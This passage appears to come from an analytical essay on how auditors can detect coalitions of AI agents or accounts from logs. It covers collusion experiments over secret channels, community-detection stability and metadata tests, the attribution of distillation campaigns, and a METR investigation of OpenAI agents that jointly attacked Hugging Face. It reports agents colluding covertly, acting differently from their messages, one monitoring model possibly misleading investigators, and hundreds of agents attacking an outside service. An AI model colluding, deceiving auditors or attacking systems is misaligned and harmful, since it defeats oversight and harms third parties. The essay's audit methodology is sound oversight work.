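| Change from the public-channel games | Secret channel only | Secret channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
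| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, even without an instruction to do so. The count of 11 out of 19 models is weak support for this, because it includes rises in collusion of any size. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would show a rise, and 11 or more would do so about 32% of the time. A count of 15 or more, as with the instruction, would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

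The agents' actions often didn't match their messages. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in advantage and the change in message rating was −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. Neither is distinguishable from zero in so small a sample. An auditor who looked only at messages could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who looked only at actions.

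The team's overall result can also fail to reveal a coalition. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage when told to seek one covertly, while the team's regret stayed close to that of honest teams. Coalitions of ordinary departments often gained no advantage because they had fewer ways to influence the outcome.

Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor knows who is in the coalition. Ten agents can form 1,013 coalitions of two or more, so an auditor who calculated the advantage for each one would have to correct for that search too. To test agent boundaries with this experiment, one could withhold the membership and check whether a grouping method finds the pair. The researchers also acknowledge that a secret channel gives two agents more opportunity to communicate, so the experiment cannot fully isolate the effect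 of secrecy.

### Does the group survive small changes?

Karrer, Levina and Newman (2007), in *Robustness of community structure in networks*, argue that an analyst should distrust groups that change when a few links move. Their method goes through the network's links and, with probability α, replaces each one with a link between two nodes chosen in proportion to their degrees. It then searches for groups again and measures how far the new partition Y differs from the original X:

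V = H(X | Y) + H(Y | X)

H(X | Y) is the number of bits per node needed to state X to someone who already knows Y. Suppose the invented log's partition changes from {A, B, C}, {D, E}, {F} to {A, B}, {C}, {D, E}, {F}. The new partition determines the old one, so the term H(old | new) is 0. The other term, H(new | old), is 0.46 bits, because half of the accounts come from a group that split two to one. The largest possible difference for six accounts is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

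The researchers compared each network's V with that of random networks with the same degrees, and also calculated the usual z-score for modularity.

| Network | Modularity | z-score | Stability compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 0.419 | 1.77 | much higher |
| University students | 0.368 | −0.19 | about the same |
| Protein structure | 0.763 | 24.5 | much higher |
| US power grid | 0.925 | 100.8 | slightly higher |

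In the karate club, about 20% of the links had to move before the partition changed as much as it would if 20% of the members switched groups at random. In the random networks, moving about 5% of the links was enough. The students' network had a similar modularity, but its four groups were no more stable than groups that arise by chance. The power grid had the highest z-score, even though much of its structure was fragile.

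A stable group can still consist of unrelated accounts. Suppose 30 strangers use an app that calls the same tool at the same minute every day. An analyst who links accounts with matching times will link each one to the other 29. If a stability test then moves a fifth of the links at random, each account keeps about 23, and the group survives. Two accounts run by the same operator but joined by only one link would lose it a fifth of the time. Stability therefore depends on how many links connect the accounts, whatever caused them.

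Karrer and colleagues say their test can only rule groups out. Even ruling groups out is risky for an auditor who is worried about missing an agent, because a faint but real group can also be fragile. The test also gives one result for the whole partition, which could hide a single stable group among many accidental ones.

An auditor can learn more by removing records from the log instead of changing the network. Removing all calls to the app's tool would make the group of 30 strangers disappear. But a real group would also disappear if the auditor removed the records of the only channel it uses to coordinate, so this check shows which records a group depends on, but not whether those records reflect coordination.

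### Comparing groups with recorded attributes

Providers also record facts about accounts, such as the company, country and payment method. If the groups match one of these attributes, it probably has something to do with how the links arose. A mismatch is harder to interpret. Peel, Larremore and Clauset, in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, give four possible reasons:

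- The attribute has nothing to do with the links.
- The attribute and the groups reflect different aspects of the network.
- The network has no groups, or they are too faint to detect.
- The algorithm performed poorly.

A mismatch between the groups an algorithm finds and a recorded attribute does not necessarily mean that the algorithm is at fault, though researchers often assume so because they treat the attribute as the correct answer, or ground truth. In the karate club network, for example, a basic stochastic block model tends to divide the members into leaders and followers, whereas the degree-corrected version comes closer to the two clubs they later joined. The degree-corrected model therefore scores better against the clubs, but the basic model might have scored better on the same network if the only recorded attribute had been who the officers were.

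Even the record of which club each member joined after a karate club split is an imperfect guide to their friendships. One member supported the president but joined the instructor's club because he was weeks away from his black belt exam and would have had to start again as a novice in the president's club. Similarly, a payment card shows who pays for an account, but the payer may be a reseller with thousands of unrelated customers.

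Peel, Larremore and Clauset propose a test of whether an attribute is related to a network's links. The test groups the nodes by the attribute, measures how briefly a block model can describe the network using those groups, and compares the result with what it gets after shuffling the labels among the nodes. They applied it to networks of friendship, work and advice among the lawyers of one firm. Of 15 combinations of a network and an attribute, 11 had p-values below 0.05. Several attributes were therefore relevant at once, and no single one gave the only correct division.

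In simulations, the test could detect a relevant attribute even when the groups were too weak for any algorithm to find from the links alone. Testing whether accounts that share a payment card form a group can therefore require much less evidence than discovering that group by searching the links. But a low p-value does not mean that the attribute is strongly related to the pattern of links.

### Why no algorithm is best for every network

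Peel, Larremore and Clauset also prove that a network alone does not determine its true groups, because different processes can produce the same links. In the invented log, the links would be identical if D and E were one operator's accounts and A and B belonged to strangers, so no algorithm that uses only the links could distinguish these cases.

A theorem about community detection states that, averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm is equally accurate. For example, four accounts can be grouped in 15 ways. If each grouping is equally likely to be the true one, whatever the links between the accounts, any answer has a 1 in 15 chance of being exactly right. *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection* (2019) concludes that an algorithm can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others.

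This average includes many cases in which the groups are unrelated to the links, and nobody would search for groups if they believed the two were unrelated. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the same point about machine learning in general, arguing that real datasets share structure that uniformly random data lack. Peel, Larremore and Clauset agree that one algorithm may be best for a restricted class of networks. The main lesson for an auditor is that an algorithm that works well on friendship networks may not work well on AI logs.

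### About 24,000 accounts in three campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies. It said the companies had used more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It attributed each campaign with "high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

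| Campaign | Exchanges | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronized traffic, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The payment and timing data support the claim that the accounts belonged together, while the metadata help identify who used them. A request that identifies a researcher is strong evidence of who used the account that sent it, but connecting hundreds of other accounts to that researcher takes further evidence.

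Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. A single operator could have caused this shift, but many unrelated customers also switch when a new model appears. The shift would be more convincing evidence of a single operator if Anthropic had compared it with the behaviour of similar customers.

"High confidence" is a judgement, and Anthropic gives no error rate for individual accounts. It also doesn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts each campaign used, except that Moonshot's used hundreds. At least one reseller mixed in unrelated customers' requests, so an account used in a campaign could also contain requests that weren't part of it. Grouping by whole accounts would then include those customers' requests in the campaign.

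### Who took part in the Hugging Face attack

Investigators had much richer evidence about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents shared, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

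OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. To check whether these were complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six, and its larger check suggested that selecting agents by their most incriminating actions had captured only roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

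OpenAI then searched for every transcript from the period that contained the board's address and found 1,196. The investigators drew another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a probable or clear author for six more, but could not trace the last one. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. With one untraced message in 100, the share of messages missing from the transcripts could be nearly 5%, so the sample alone supports a figure of about 95%. The sample also counts messages rather than agents, so it provides little evidence about agents that rarely wrote.

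METR's figure of about 1,200 participants is therefore well supported. The figure of roughly 700 attackers is less certain, because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged from the transcripts which agents had attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped to prepare the attack. METR warns that its AI assistants made errors that its investigators did not notice for some time. About 5% of the agents involved were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. The count also depends on what counts as taking part. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, but some may have done so only briefly.

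Names caused further confusion. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and later learned that it was part of an agent's name. The fuller set of transcripts let them confirm that a name usually referred to one agent, but one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. Afterward, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages.

Some communication took place elsewhere, and the investigation did not cover events before or after the period OpenAI had set. It is also unclear how many agents there were, if an agent is any unit that pursues an outcome. The members shared discoveries and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the group, but they also had separate tasks and came into conflict. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine contained assignments directly or indirectly from one leading coordinator. An auditor could draw a boundary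 around everyone on the board, around the agents that followed this coordinator, or around each agent.

### What each kind of evidence can confirm or refute

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Groups planted in artificial networks | The method finds groups of that design | A claim that the method works on all networks |
| Groups and non-groups planted in a real log | Detection and false-alarm rates for similar groups | A claim of lower error rates for such groups |
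| A known joint objective | A given coalition did better than the other agents | A claim that the coalition gained, but not that it tried to |
| Stability under small changes | The grouping does not depend on a few links | A claim that the links clearly support this partition |
| Payment or company records | A common payer or employer | Very little, since one operator can use several cards |
| Metadata that identify a person | Who probably used the accounts that carry them | A claim that someone else was the only user |
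| Messages traced to their writers | Who communicated, and about what | A claim that the members had no contact |

A lack of supporting evidence usually counts against a claim less than contradictory evidence does. Accounts with different payment cards may still have one operator, and agents that never wrote on one message board may have used another.

Several kinds of evidence are much more convincing together if no single innocent cause could explain them all. A reseller can give thousands of strangers the same payment card, network address and software schedule, so finding that accounts share all three may be little more convincing than finding that they share one. Messages in which the account holders divide up a job would add much more, because strangers who share a reseller have no reason to write them.
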